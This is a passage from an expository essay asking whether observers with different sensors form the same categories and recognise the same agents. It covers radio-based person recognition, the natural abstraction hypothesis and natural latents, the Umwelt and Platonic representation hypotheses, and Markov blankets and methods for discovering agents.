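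The network still recognised people reliably from beamforming feedback when they walked faster, carried a crate or wore a backpack. It couldn't match recordings of the empty room to the person who had been there just before or after, so it wasn't simply recognising the conditions at that time of day.

But recognition depended heavily on where the devices were. The researchers recorded each walk from four positions at once, using identical sensors. When they trained the network on one position and tested it on the others, accuracy was mostly below 5 percent, compared with about 0.6 percent for guessing. It rose above 25 percent in only one case, when the two sets of antennas were in the same place at different heights. The patterns this network used to recognize a person were therefore mostly specific to one position.

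The study doesn't establish how much of the pattern comes from the person. Each participant did all their walks in one session of up to an hour, presumably wearing the same shoes and carrying the same things in their pockets. The network also always matched a walk to one of the people in its training data, so Todt and colleagues couldn't test how it would respond to a stranger.

A second network was trained to identify 100 people from the movements of the skeletons that RF-Pose produced. It was right 83.4 percent of the time with no wall in the way and 84.4 percent of the time through a wall. RF-Pose itself had never been trained on those people.

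### What radio picks out without a camera

The simplest thing radio data yield without a camera or a template is a moving reflector, a patch of space where the echo is changing. It may be a person, a dog or a door, or just a hand if the rest of the body is still. Two people walking close together can form one reflector, because RF-Pose's antennas resolve only 15 degrees, or about 80 centimetres at three metres.

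Detecting people by their breathing picks out a different unit, because it groups echoes by rhythm. Todt and colleagues list several systems that estimate a person's breathing rate from Wi-Fi. The unit includes a blanket that rises and falls with a sleeper's chest, but not the sleeper's legs. Two people lying side by side may be too close to separate by position, but if one takes 12 breaths a minute and the other 15, about 20 seconds of data can separate them. If they breathe at the same rate, they may appear as one sleeper. An engineer has to decide which range of rates counts as breathing.

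A gait signature lets a system match a person walking today to one it detected yesterday. The system doesn't need an outline of the body, but during training someone has to tell it which walks belong to the same person. The method also works only while the person is walking.

These units can divide the same scene differently. Suppose a woman carries her sleeping baby across a room and sits down. While she walks, she and the baby are one moving reflector. When she sits still, the reflector disappears and two breathing rhythms remain, perhaps 15 and 40 breaths a minute. Her gait signature covers both her and the baby, so a system might not match it to her walk without the baby. A camera-trained network would probably draw a skeleton for the woman. Whether it also drew one for the baby would depend partly on whether the vision program that labeled its training data had marked babies in their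 parents' arms.

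## Do observers with different sensors arrive at the same categories?

In a room with two sleeping people, a radio sensor that groups echoes by breathing registers both, while one that detects footsteps registers nobody. More data won't make the two systems agree, because engineers gave each a fixed rule. An observer that can learn might link the breathing to earlier footsteps from the same person, and so come to group echoes by person. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), expects this kind of agreement to be common because of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

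### The natural abstraction hypothesis

A natural abstraction is a summary of a system that many different observers should find useful for prediction. Wentworth hypothesizes that most of the detail inside a physical thing makes no difference far away, so a short summary is enough to predict its effects there. He also hypothesizes that these summaries are largely the concepts people already use, such as trees and cars, and that many kinds of learner, biological or artificial, will learn roughly the same ones.

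His standard example is a gas. A molecule of air travels about 70 nanometres between collisions, nearly 200 times its own width, so each collision multiplies an error in its position by about 200. If an observer knew the position to within a billionth of the molecule's width, the error would be as large as the molecule after four collisions, which take less than a nanosecond. The observer could then no longer tell what the molecule would hit next. Collisions don't change the number of molecules, their total energy or the volume of the box. An observer can work out the pressure and temperature from these quantities, and has little reason to record anything else about the gas.

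Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set. A mind may have the concept of a tree or lack it, but he doesn't expect a continuous range of concepts that are almost "tree". If so, an observer's interests affect which of these concepts it uses, but not which ones exist.

He illustrates this with a scatter of points in six clumps, arranged in two rows of three. One clustering method might find all six clumps, another the two rows and another the three columns, but none should find something halfway between. In the same picture, an observer that sensed only height would find two groups, and one that sensed only left-right position would find three. If the clumps are equally large, knowing a point's row doesn't help predict its column. Two observers could therefore both choose categories from Wentworth's list, yet one observer's categories might give no information about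 the other's.

### What an observer can tell apart

Martín Soto questioned Wentworth about this in an exchange that Soto later published. Soto suggested that pressure is useful to those who care about large-scale patterns, but that someone who cared only about the position of one particular molecule would have no use for it.

Wentworth answered that such a person couldn't do any better. Unless the person measured the molecules extremely precisely, collisions would soon make the position unpredictable, and pressure, temperature and volume would contain all the information that still helped. In his view, what observers can measure determines which states they can distinguish, and their only choice is whether to discard more information.

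Soto applied this to the senses. An observer's observable set is the set of distinctions between states of the world that its sensors allow it to make. A good summary summarizes that set, so an observer with different receptors may have a different set and need a different summary. Wentworth agreed, so the hypothesis as he defends it doesn't require a tick and a zoologist to form the same concept of a dog.

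But observers can enlarge their observable sets. People can't see infrared, but they have built thermal cameras that turn it into visible images. Soto proposed that two observers who had both learned to do this would keep adding distinctions, since more of them are sometimes useful, until the peculiarities of their original senses hardly mattered. Wentworth agreed with that too, and had already argued that some goals push observers in this direction. When players learn a game's winning conditions only late in the game, they do best to gather resources and information early, because these will help whatever the conditions turn out to be.

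Almost by definition, sensors limit what an observer can distinguish, so different sensors may lead to different summaries. Instruments can extend these limits, and biologists have used them to measure the heat that a tick senses, the voltages on a fish's skin and the magnetic field around a turtle. The expectation is that other observers would also build such instruments and that their enlarged sets would be similar, but nobody has shown either. Soto himself found the expectation reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments for it.

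In practice, an observer also needs a reason to look. People lived beside bats for thousands of years before anyone recorded an ultrasonic call. A learner with limited time and memory will learn the abstractions that serve its present aims, even if it could in principle learn the others. Bats and fish don't build instruments, so only the first half of the exchange applies to them.

### Natural latents

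Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave part of the idea an exact form. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain data without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a latent Λ. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first, mediation, requires that once Λ is known, neither part gives any further information about the other:

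P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second, redundancy, requires that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature nearly meets both conditions for two well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either region, and an observer who has that reading learns nothing more about the molecules in one region by examining those in the other. The bias of a die meets the conditions for two batches of 500 rolls, but not for two single rolls, because one roll reveals very little about the bias.

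In the theorem, two observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything that X₁ and X₂ might do, but may explain it with different latents. Each latent must satisfy mediation, which means it accounts for all the connections between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, so that anyone who had Bob's concept could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

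To prove this, first suppose Alice's latent is natural. Then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is something the two parts have in common. In Bob's model, whatever they have in common must pass through his latent, so his latent determines hers. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, since X₁ accounts for its own connection with X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

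The result is robust to small errors. In an example from the paper, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Suppose Alice's concept is whether the first batch had more heads or tails, and Bob's is the coin's bias. Knowing the second batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's answer, where a fair coin flip has one bit. By the theorem, knowing Bob's concept then leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about hers.

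Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a condition they call Agreement on Observables, which requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the same observables. Whether the theorem applies to observers with different sensors depends on this condition. It doesn't have to cover everything the two can sense, so observers whose senses partly overlap could meet it for the overlap. But if Alice has only eyes and Bob has only an electric sense, she predicts patterns of light and he predicts voltages, so they share no observables. The theorem doesn't apply to them, so it doesn't imply that they will disagree.

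If X₁ is what the eye receives from an object and X₂ is what the electric sense receives, a natural latent over the two would be something each observer could calculate from its own data. But Alice has only X₁. She can calculate countless functions from an image, and nothing in it shows her which of them Bob could also calculate. An elephantnose fish, which has both senses, could find out, but a person watching a shark could not by sight alone.

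The theorem also assumes that the observers agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The parts can be regions of space or periods of time, so this is a weaker assumption than agreement on objects. But observers with different sensors might not agree even on this division.

### Shape and material

Observers with different sensors can sort the same objects into very different categories. Suppose there are 100 objects, of which half are spheres and half cubes, and half are metal and half plastic. One observer sees the objects and sorts them by shape. The other has an electric sense too coarse to detect shape, so it sorts them by material.

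Every glimpse of an object reveals its shape. If the glimpses otherwise vary at random, shape is a natural latent over any two of them. In the same way, material is a natural latent over any two electric images. Each observer's category fully meets the definition for its own data, but this doesn't establish whether the two categories match.

That depends on the objects. Let p be the fraction of objects that fit the pattern "spheres are metal and cubes are plastic". The information that the two sortings share, in bits, is

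1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Objects that fit the pattern | Shared information |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 75% | 0.19 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |
| 100% | 1 bit |

At 50 percent, there are 25 objects of each combination, and knowing an object's shape is no help in guessing its material. At 100 percent, the observers make the same two piles, although neither can detect the property that the other one uses. At 90 percent, the piles differ by only ten objects, yet the sortings share little more than half a bit. (Two unrelated sortings would already match for half of the objects, so 90 percent agreement is less impressive than it sounds.)

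There is also no compromise category at 90 percent that both observers could calculate exactly. Such a category would have to be a function of shape that always equals some function of material. Since all four combinations of shape and material occur, the only such function puts every object in the same category.

Whether observers with different sensors arrive at the same categories depends on how the properties they sense are correlated in the world. They are likely to agree on edges because many properties change together at the surface of a solid object. They may also agree on kinds of thing, because a common cause can make properties correlate. A tree species' genome affects the outline of its leaves, the chemistry of its scent and the structure of its wood, so observers that see, smell or echolocate could all arrive at something like the species.

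Even then, the match is imperfect. The whitebark pine grows as an upright tree in mild places and as a sprawling shrub high on mountains. An observer that sorted plants by outline would group the sprawling form with other shrubs. Foam is a similar exception for adult bats, which have learned that wide things echo strongly, because it echoes weakly even when it is wide.

Instruments change the example in the way Soto described. If the first observer builds an electrode and the second builds a camera, each can separate metal spheres, plastic spheres, metal cubes and plastic cubes, whatever the value of p. Each can then make every distinction the other can. They may still use different piles day to day, sorting by shape if they want things that roll or by material if they want things that conduct.

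### Is the agreement in the world or in the observers?

Alfred Harwood thinks that observers share abstractions almost entirely because they are alike. Suppose two systems with the same goals explore the same surroundings, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one. The first may form a concept of blue that the second lacks. Defenders of natural abstractions would presumably reply that this doesn't count against their view, because the cameras explain the difference. But Harwood suspects that, for any abstraction, he could change an observer's senses, goals or memory limits so that it failed to form that abstraction. If all these cases are allowed as exceptions, the only claim left is that similar observers in similar surroundings form similar concepts, which few people would dispute.

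A simple game isolates the effect of goals. Two programs each play on a six-by-six grid of pixels, which they can switch between black and white. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the central four-by-four square. The programs have the same view of the grid and the same small amount of memory, but one needs the category "top half" and the other needs "central square". Each half of the grid has 18 pixels, eight of them in the central square, so knowing which half a pixel is in doesn't help predict whether it is in the square. The two categories therefore share 0 bits of information.

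The game is weaker evidence against Wentworth than it looks. Each round starts with random pixels, none of which helps to predict another, so there are no correlations for a natural latent to capture. Only the goal favours one way of dividing the grid over another. A forest, unlike the grid, does contain such correlations. And if both programs played on one board, the first would have to learn about the central square to predict the second, so the second program's category would become useful to the first.

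Goals may also matter less when an observer has many of them. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* reports an experiment in which neural networks learned different relational tasks about a set of cities. Networks trained on several tasks at once developed similar internal layouts of the cities, even if they had no task in common. But some tasks seriously damaged a network's ability to fit a new city into its layout later. The experiment varied the networks' tasks, so it supports Wentworth's view of general goals but does not test the effect of different sensors.

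Harwood's camera example is harder to answer than his game example. One reply is that people who are deaf and blind learn concepts that seem to depend on sight and hearing. Helen Keller learned to speak, and some deafblind people can follow speech by resting a hand on the speaker's face. This is good evidence that a flexible learner can get past the limits of its senses. But Keller's teachers already had the concepts and spent years teaching them to her, and two observers who had never met would not have that help.

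The May 2026 online essay *convergent abstraction hypothesis* takes a position between Wentworth's and Harwood's, using an analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all had to swim fast. Octopuses and squid hunt in the same water, but they have no backbone and look quite different. The essay proposes that abstractions also converge conditionally, when learners have similar data, face similar pressures and are built alike in relevant respects. It lists sensors among the things that learners can share, and predicts that learners that rely on vision will form different abstractions from those that rely on sonar or smell, but offers no experiment to support this prediction.

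On this account, some abstractions should still be very widespread because they save so much memory. An apple has around 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a few numbers, such as its position and momentum, are often enough to predict what it will do. Almost any observer with limited memory would therefore benefit from treating the apple as one object.

The essay's best evidence is about image classifiers, which agree with people about most photographs of apples. Changing the pixels in a way that a person can barely see can make a classifier label an apple as a toaster, so agreement on ordinary photographs didn't mean that classifiers and people shared the same concept. Other researchers then trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Fooling these classifiers required changes that made sense to people. For example, a picture of a cloud altered to pass as a mountain had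 a dark outline, with the white of the cloud as snow. This constraint on learning moved the classifiers' concepts closer to human ones, even though the photographs were of the same kind as before.

Wentworth could reply that wings evolved several times because air obeys the same laws everywhere, so convergence results from the structure of the world. The essay partly accepts this, since it treats natural latents as one important source of convergence. The two positions lead to different predictions only when the observer changes and the world stays the same.

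### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Researchers have a similar debate about neural networks. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and researchers can compare which inputs have similar lists in different networks. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies, the representations of more powerful networks were more alike than those of weaker ones. A 2021 paper named this the Anna Karenina scenario, after the first line of Tolstoy's novel, because successful models may all be alike while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues went further and proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

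Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, think the conclusion is premature. They propose that a system's representations are determined by its Umwelt, which includes its surroundings, senses, means of acting, goals and energy supply. For an artificial network, the counterparts are its architecture, training data and objective. They propose that two systems represent things alike to the extent that these constraints overlap, and so predict partial alignment, in which some systems share some of their representations.

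Under the hypothesis that all good systems converge on one model of reality, a representation that only one system has is probably an error. Bosch and colleagues instead expect many such representations to be useful adaptations. A network that recognises dog breeds uses different features from one that finds tumours, and neither is the better model of the world. They point out that species differ systematically, as with bees' ultraviolet vision, and that many image networks rely on texture where people rely on shape.

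This evidence counts against the idea that present systems have converged. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they would converge with unlimited data and capacity, because comparing living bees and people cannot test that claim. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee with a larger brain and more experience would come to represent the world as a human does, but they acknowledge that the question is theoretical.

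Bosch and colleagues concede that a few representations may be universal. Echolocation, sight, touch and whiskers provide very different information, yet all of them can reveal a solid object that blocks the way. Bosch and colleagues would explain these shared representations by a need that all these animals have, and they dispute only how common and important such representations are. The transfer experiments with fish, dolphins and bumblebees fit this concession well.

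Bosch and colleagues' most useful point is that researchers have compared a narrow range of networks. Most image networks learn from photographs people took of places where people live, often with labels for things people have named, and their designs borrow from human vision. If such networks agree with one another and with human brains, this might be because they all come from one small region of the possible Umwelten. Bosch and colleagues call for comparisons that sample more widely, and mention smell and echolocation as neglected senses.

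The hypothesis's list of constraints is open-ended, so almost any agreement or disagreement between observers can be explained afterwards by constraints they do or don't share. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to say in advance which constraints matter and by how much. Following the shape and material example, they could train some networks on simulated images of objects and others on simulated electric fields, and vary how often shape and material go together. If correlations in the world drive convergence, the networks' categories should grow more alike as shape and material go together more often, with the sensors unchanged.

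### Networks that look at the same galaxies

The closest thing to a direct test comes from astronomy, where different instruments observe the same objects. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave galaxy images to neural networks from eleven families. The images came from ground-based optical telescopes and from the James Webb Space Telescope, which detects infrared. The researchers also used spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength and contain no image.

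To compare two representations, Borrell and colleagues counted how many of the ten galaxies closest to a given galaxy were the same in both. They also measured how well the overall layouts matched. Networks that were better at predicting physical properties, such as a galaxy's mass, tended to have more near neighbours in common, even when one had images and the other had spectra. The match between overall layouts showed no such trend. They take this as support for a weaker, "Aristotelian" version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which systems converge on which things are alike but not on the overall layout.

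In *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026) tested how useful that agreement is. They examined 36 networks, layer by layer, in 139 comparisons between one telescope survey and another. In every comparison, near neighbours matched more than chance would explain in at least one layer. Most of the agreement remained after they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift (the stretching of a galaxy's light, which indicates its distance).

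They then fitted a simple formula to predict a galaxy's redshift from a network's representation of one telescope's images, and applied it unchanged to the representation of the other telescope's images. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average every time. Within one survey, the formula averaged 0.503. Between the optical and infrared surveys, every score was below zero, with a median of −1.43, so guessing the average would have been much better.

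Despite this failure, the networks might still put the galaxies into the same groups. Two street maps can agree about which houses are neighbours even if one has north at the top and the other has east. A rule such as "houses further up the page are colder" might work on the first map and fail on the second, but turning the second map would fix it. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately allowed no such adjustment, and showed only that the networks' codes aren't interchangeable without it.

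The agreement may also be weaker than "significant" suggests. Borrell and colleagues had about 18,600 galaxies with both spectra and optical images. Two lists of ten neighbours drawn at random from that set would share about one entry in 1,860. If the actual lists shared one in 100, that would be nearly 19 times the chance rate, but 99 percent of the neighbours would still differ. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* reports that a team at the Swiss university re-examined the Platonic hypothesis because of doubts like this about what the similarity scores mean, and found a more complicated picture.

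These observers also differ less than their instruments do. Most of the networks were trained on ordinary photographs and videos, so Bosch and colleagues' objection about human-centred data applies to them. Borrell and colleagues also used one network trained on spectra and no everyday photographs. They list its training as contrastive, which in astronomy can mean learning to match each spectrum to an image of the same galaxy. If the network was trained that way, some of the agreement came from its training.

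Finally, the astronomers had paired the galaxies one to one before any network saw them. The atmosphere blurs the main ground-based images by about 0.7 arcseconds, so two galaxies half an arcsecond apart would merge, while the Webb telescope could show them separately. Whoever compiles the matched catalogue has to decide how to handle such a pair. The networks receive only the finished catalogue, so comparing them can show only whether they treat the same listed galaxies as alike.

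## Would different sensors find the same agents?

Most scenes on Earth contain agents, which are things that pursue goals. An observer looking for agents has to notice that they are present, find their edges and count them, and can succeed at one of these tasks but fail at the others. A tick that smells butyric acid has noticed a mammal, but the smell has no outline and could come from one dog or two. Someone watching a hermit crab can count one crab and still not know whether to draw its edge at the skin or the shell.

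### Heat and motion as signs of life

Living things use energy, and most signs of their presence result from that use. Energy keeps a mammal warm, drives breathing and wingbeats, and maintains the cell membranes whose capacitance an electric fish can sense. Observers with different senses can therefore detect the same animal through different effects of its energy use, but they will also miss different animals. A heat sensor or a motion detector would barely register a cold frog sitting still on a riverbed, but an electric fish might still sense its capacitance.

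Rattlesnakes detect infrared radiation, which lets them find warm prey at night. Schraft, Bakken and Clark (2019), in *Infrared-sensing snakes select ambush orientation based on thermal backgrounds*, tracked wild sidewinder rattlesnakes to their ambush sites. The researchers took thermal panoramas there and moved simulated prey across the images. They report that the direction a snake faces depends on the thermal background.

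A heat sensor can pick out prey only if the prey's temperature differs from that of the ground behind it. The radiation from a surface rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so fur at 35 °C gives off about 14 percent more than ground at 25 °C. The same fur would not stand out against ground at 35 °C.

California ground squirrels use this sense against the snakes. A squirrel that meets a snake waves its tail from side to side. Rundus and colleagues (2007), in *Ground squirrels use an infrared signal to deter rattlesnake predation*, found that the squirrels also warm their tails when the snake is a rattlesnake, but not when it is a gopher snake, which can't sense infrared. When the researchers showed rattlesnakes a robotic squirrel, the snakes shifted further from hunting to defending themselves when its waving tail was heated than when it wasn't.

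The robot experiment shows that the heat affects rattlesnakes, whatever causes it. The squirrel's tail may warm because a venomous snake agitates the squirrel more, but gopher snakes are dangerous too. According to *Killing behaviors in rodents*, ground squirrels made up 44 percent of the food, by weight, in the stomachs of gopher snakes. A person without a thermal camera would see only a waving tail, whether the squirrel was facing a rattlesnake or a gopher snake.

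For animals that hunt or flee by sight, movement is often a better sign of life than warmth. Researchers can study this in domestic chicks by keeping them in darkness from hatching until the test, so that nothing they have seen can explain their choices. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that such chicks are drawn to shapes that change speed and to simple shapes that start moving on their own. It credits the second result to Mascalzoni and colleagues. *A spontaneous gravity prior* found that the chicks also prefer things that move upwards, which few lifeless things keep doing on their own.

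Some other motion cues have failed to attract naïve chicks. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* (Rosa-Salva, Hernik and colleagues, 2023) reports one such result. Experiments on speed alone have given conflicting results.

Noticing that something is alive is also not the same as treating it as having a goal. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children* describes an experiment in which five-month-old babies saw a box reverse direction or stay still after something hit it. They were surprised if the box had earlier moved only in someone's hand, but not if it had moved by itself. Yet the article cites several studies in which starting to move by itself was neither necessary nor sufficient for babies to treat a thing as pursuing a goal.

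Something seems to move by itself when the observer detects nothing pushing it, so whether it seems to do so depends on the observer's sensors. A chick can't see air, so a leaf in the wind may look self-propelled to the chick. A drone rising from a field looks self-propelled to a person, but someone with a radio receiver may detect the command that launched it.

### A boundary as a Markov blanket

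To find an agent's edge, some researchers use a statistical definition. Let X be the variables inside a system and Y the variables outside it. A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that makes X and Y independent once an observer knows B:

P(X, Y | B) = P(X | B) × P(Y | B)

For a lizard, X could be the temperature deep in its body, B the temperature of its skin and Y the temperature of the air. The air can warm the lizard's insides only through its skin. Someone who knew the skin temperature well enough would learn nothing more about the insides from a weather report. (The equation has the same form as the mediation condition for a natural latent, but here B is something in the system that an observer could measure.)

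The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later made them part of the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that defines a "thing" by the blanket separating it from its environment.

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, give a version for systems that change over time. The inside and the outside each change in response to their own state and the boundary, with their own random noise, and neither acts directly on the other. The inside and outside are then independent once an observer knows the boundary's whole history.

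The history matters because, as Beck and Ramstead point out, a system built this way generally has no blanket in its long-run statistics, which describe how its variables relate at a single moment. The lizard's insides and the air both still hold some of this morning's warmth, so the skin temperature at noon doesn't account for everything they share. A sensor that records continuously could therefore find a boundary that one taking occasional snapshots would miss.

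### How a poor sensor breaks the blanket

A perfect blanket can seem to leak if the observer measures it badly. Suppose B has a variance of 1, and X and Y each equal 0.8 × B plus independent noise with a variance of 0.36. X and Y then also have a variance of 1, and each correlates with B at 0.8. They correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, entirely because of B.

A sensor now reads B with some random error. Its reliability, r, is the share of the variance in its readings that comes from B. If all the variables follow bell curves, B still has a variance of 1 − r for an observer who knows the reading.

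This leftover variation affects both X and Y, so it gives them a covariance of 0.64 × (1 − r). Each of them has a remaining variance of 0.36 + 0.64 × (1 − r), or 1 − 0.64r. A correlation is the covariance divided by the variance when both variances are equal, so the correlation that remains is

0.64 × (1 − r) / (1 − 0.64r)

| Reliability of the reading | Correlation left between inside and outside |
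|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0 (B unseen) | 0.64 |

Collecting more data with the same sensor makes an observer more likely to reject a boundary that really exists. With 50 sets of measurements, the observer could hardly tell a correlation of 0.15 from chance and would probably accept B as the boundary. With 1,000 sets, the correlation would be unmistakable, and the observer would reject B.

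Adding sensors helps if their errors are independent. The average of nine simultaneous readings, each with a reliability of 0.5, has a reliability of 0.9.

Errors in measuring X and Y can have the opposite effect, because they weaken the correlation between the readings. If the inside and the outside affect each other directly, a poor sensor can hide the link and make a boundary seem to exist where there isn't one. An observer who can't sense B at all finds that X and Y vary together and may treat them as one thing.

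### Do blankets belong to the world or to models?

A system can have many blankets. Suppose a hermit crab's nerves affect its skin, its skin affects the water inside the shell, and that water affects the open sea, with each part acting only on its neighbours. The skin and the water in the shell are both blankets, because the skin separates the nerves from everything further out and the water separates the crab from the sea. In a model that leaves out the skin, only the water remains as a blanket.

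*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2020) argues that writers on the free energy principle have confused two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a statistical model and helps a researcher make inferences. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary, such as the one between an organism and its environment. Evidence for a Pearl blanket doesn't establish that there is a Friston blanket. The version published in 2022 adds that using blankets to draw conclusions about what exists requires further philosophical premises that the success of the mathematics can't supply.

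The article drew 35 commentaries. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that the distinction is useful but think it is too sharp, and that there is a continuum between a blanket as a tool and a blanket as part of the world. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, is more pessimistic and argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head.

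Researchers also disagree about how common Markov blankets are. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) argues that they are difficult to construct in systems that are not in equilibrium, such as living things. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) replies that blankets are rare in small systems but present in essentially all large ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) makes the same claim but concedes that the result is about "soft blankets", which don't completely separate the inside from the outside.

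This reply creates a problem for anyone using blankets to find agents. If nearly every large system has a blanket, having one doesn't distinguish a crab from a pond. If blankets may leak a little, an observer also has to decide how much leakage to allow. A correlation of 0.15 could come from a soft blanket measured perfectly or from a perfect blanket measured with a reliability of 0.9, and the observer can't tell which from the correlation alone. Bruineberg and colleagues' objection is therefore especially strong when observers have different sensors, because they start with different variables and different errors.

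### Letting an algorithm choose the boundary

Beck and Ramstead agree that a blanket gives only one of many possible ways to divide a system, and they propose a rule for choosing among them. Their algorithm takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element as inside, boundary or environment. The labels can change from moment to moment, but an element can't pass from the inside to the environment without first belonging to the boundary. The algorithm looks for the labels that give the simplest account of how the whole system changes.

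Beck and Ramstead's algorithm can find things whose matter changes over time. They simulated a burning fuse and gave the algorithm the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at 200 places along it. In the best solutions, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object that moved along the fuse, with a boundary in front and behind.

In a simulation of Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which hanging balls knock against each other, the algorithm produced two answers. The more common one labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with balls briefly joining the boundary as they collided. The other labelled the still balls as the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the toy in these two ways. Because the algorithm produced both answers from the same data, observers with identical sensors could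 also disagree about where the object ends.

The algorithm counted objects less well in a simulation of particles that form something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. It could use up to 11 objects and used five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. A biologist would probably count one cell with two parts that changed over time.

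None of these objects has to pursue a goal, so the algorithm finds things rather than agents. For Beck and Ramstead, a good label helps to predict and compress the data, but they don't claim that the algorithm's labels reveal what ultimately exists.

None of the runs varied the sensors, but the fuse would be a good case to try first. In one run, the flame went out partway along the fuse. A temperature sensor would show the hot region fading away, while a sensor for fuel alone would show a sharp edge between burnt and unburnt fuse that stopped moving and remained. An observer using only the temperature sensor would say that the object had gone, but one using only the fuel sensor might say that it had come to rest.

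### Testing what a system would do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Cheese is in the right-hand square nine times in ten and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. If it sets off to the right, it gets the cheese with probability

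0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

Setting off to the left gives it a probability of 0.3. The experimenters then change the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four, and let it learn this over many trials. The two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants cheese will start setting off to the left, away from where the cheese usually is, while a clockwork mouse would keep going right.

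Further changes show what the mouse is trying to get. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means. Getting the cheese matters to the mouse even when it leads to nothing else, so the method labels it the goal. The method then counts agents by grouping decisions that are linked through the goals they serve.

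Intervention helps because many systems behave alike until someone changes their circumstances. The rock and a well-adjusted valve can let through the same trickle of water for years. *Attribution of Selfhood Based on Simple Behavioral Cues* draws on the work of the psychologist Heider, who thought that people judge whether something has intentions in a similar way, by looking at whether it reaches the same end by different means.

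An observer can also make up for poor sensing by acting on the system. If an experimenter fits the lizard with a jacket that keeps its skin at a constant temperature, the skin no longer has to be measured accurately, because the variation that linked the inside to the air is gone. If the jacket leaves a tenth of the usual variance in skin temperature, the leftover correlation between the inside and the air is 0.15, the same as with a sensor of reliability 0.9.

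The test works only if the observer can change how the world responds and the system has a chance to learn about the change. A thermostat fails, because it wouldn't change its settings if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat and its designers pass when taken together, since the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. The agent then includes both the device and a design office that may be far away.

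The observer's choice of variables also affects what counts as a decision or a goal. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, the variables are a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, their method labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. The thermometer becomes the decision if the observer leaves out the blueprint, and the goal if the observer leaves out the correctness of the readings.

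When an observer can't sense where a decision is made, the method therefore attributes the decision to whatever it directly affects. It may then identify the behaviour correctly but assign it to the wrong body.

The level of detail in a model can also change how many agents the method finds. Some learning programs have one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how well they will turn out. The method finds two agents in a detailed model of such a program and one in a coarser model. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

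### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about what to count. They argue that each of four conditions for agency involves such a choice.

An agent needs a boundary, but the boundary of a person feeling their way with a stick could include the stick or leave it out. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, which can depend on the variables in the model, as the thermometer example shows. It needs a goal, but any behaviour fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat that always calls for 20 °C could have that as its goal. An agent must also adapt to what happens to it, and observers can disagree about which changes count. A chess program that always answers a given position with the same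 move adapts to the board, but an observer could also call it a fixed rule.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They show convincingly that judging whether a single system is an agent requires these choices. They also call the choices arbitrary, which is less convincing.

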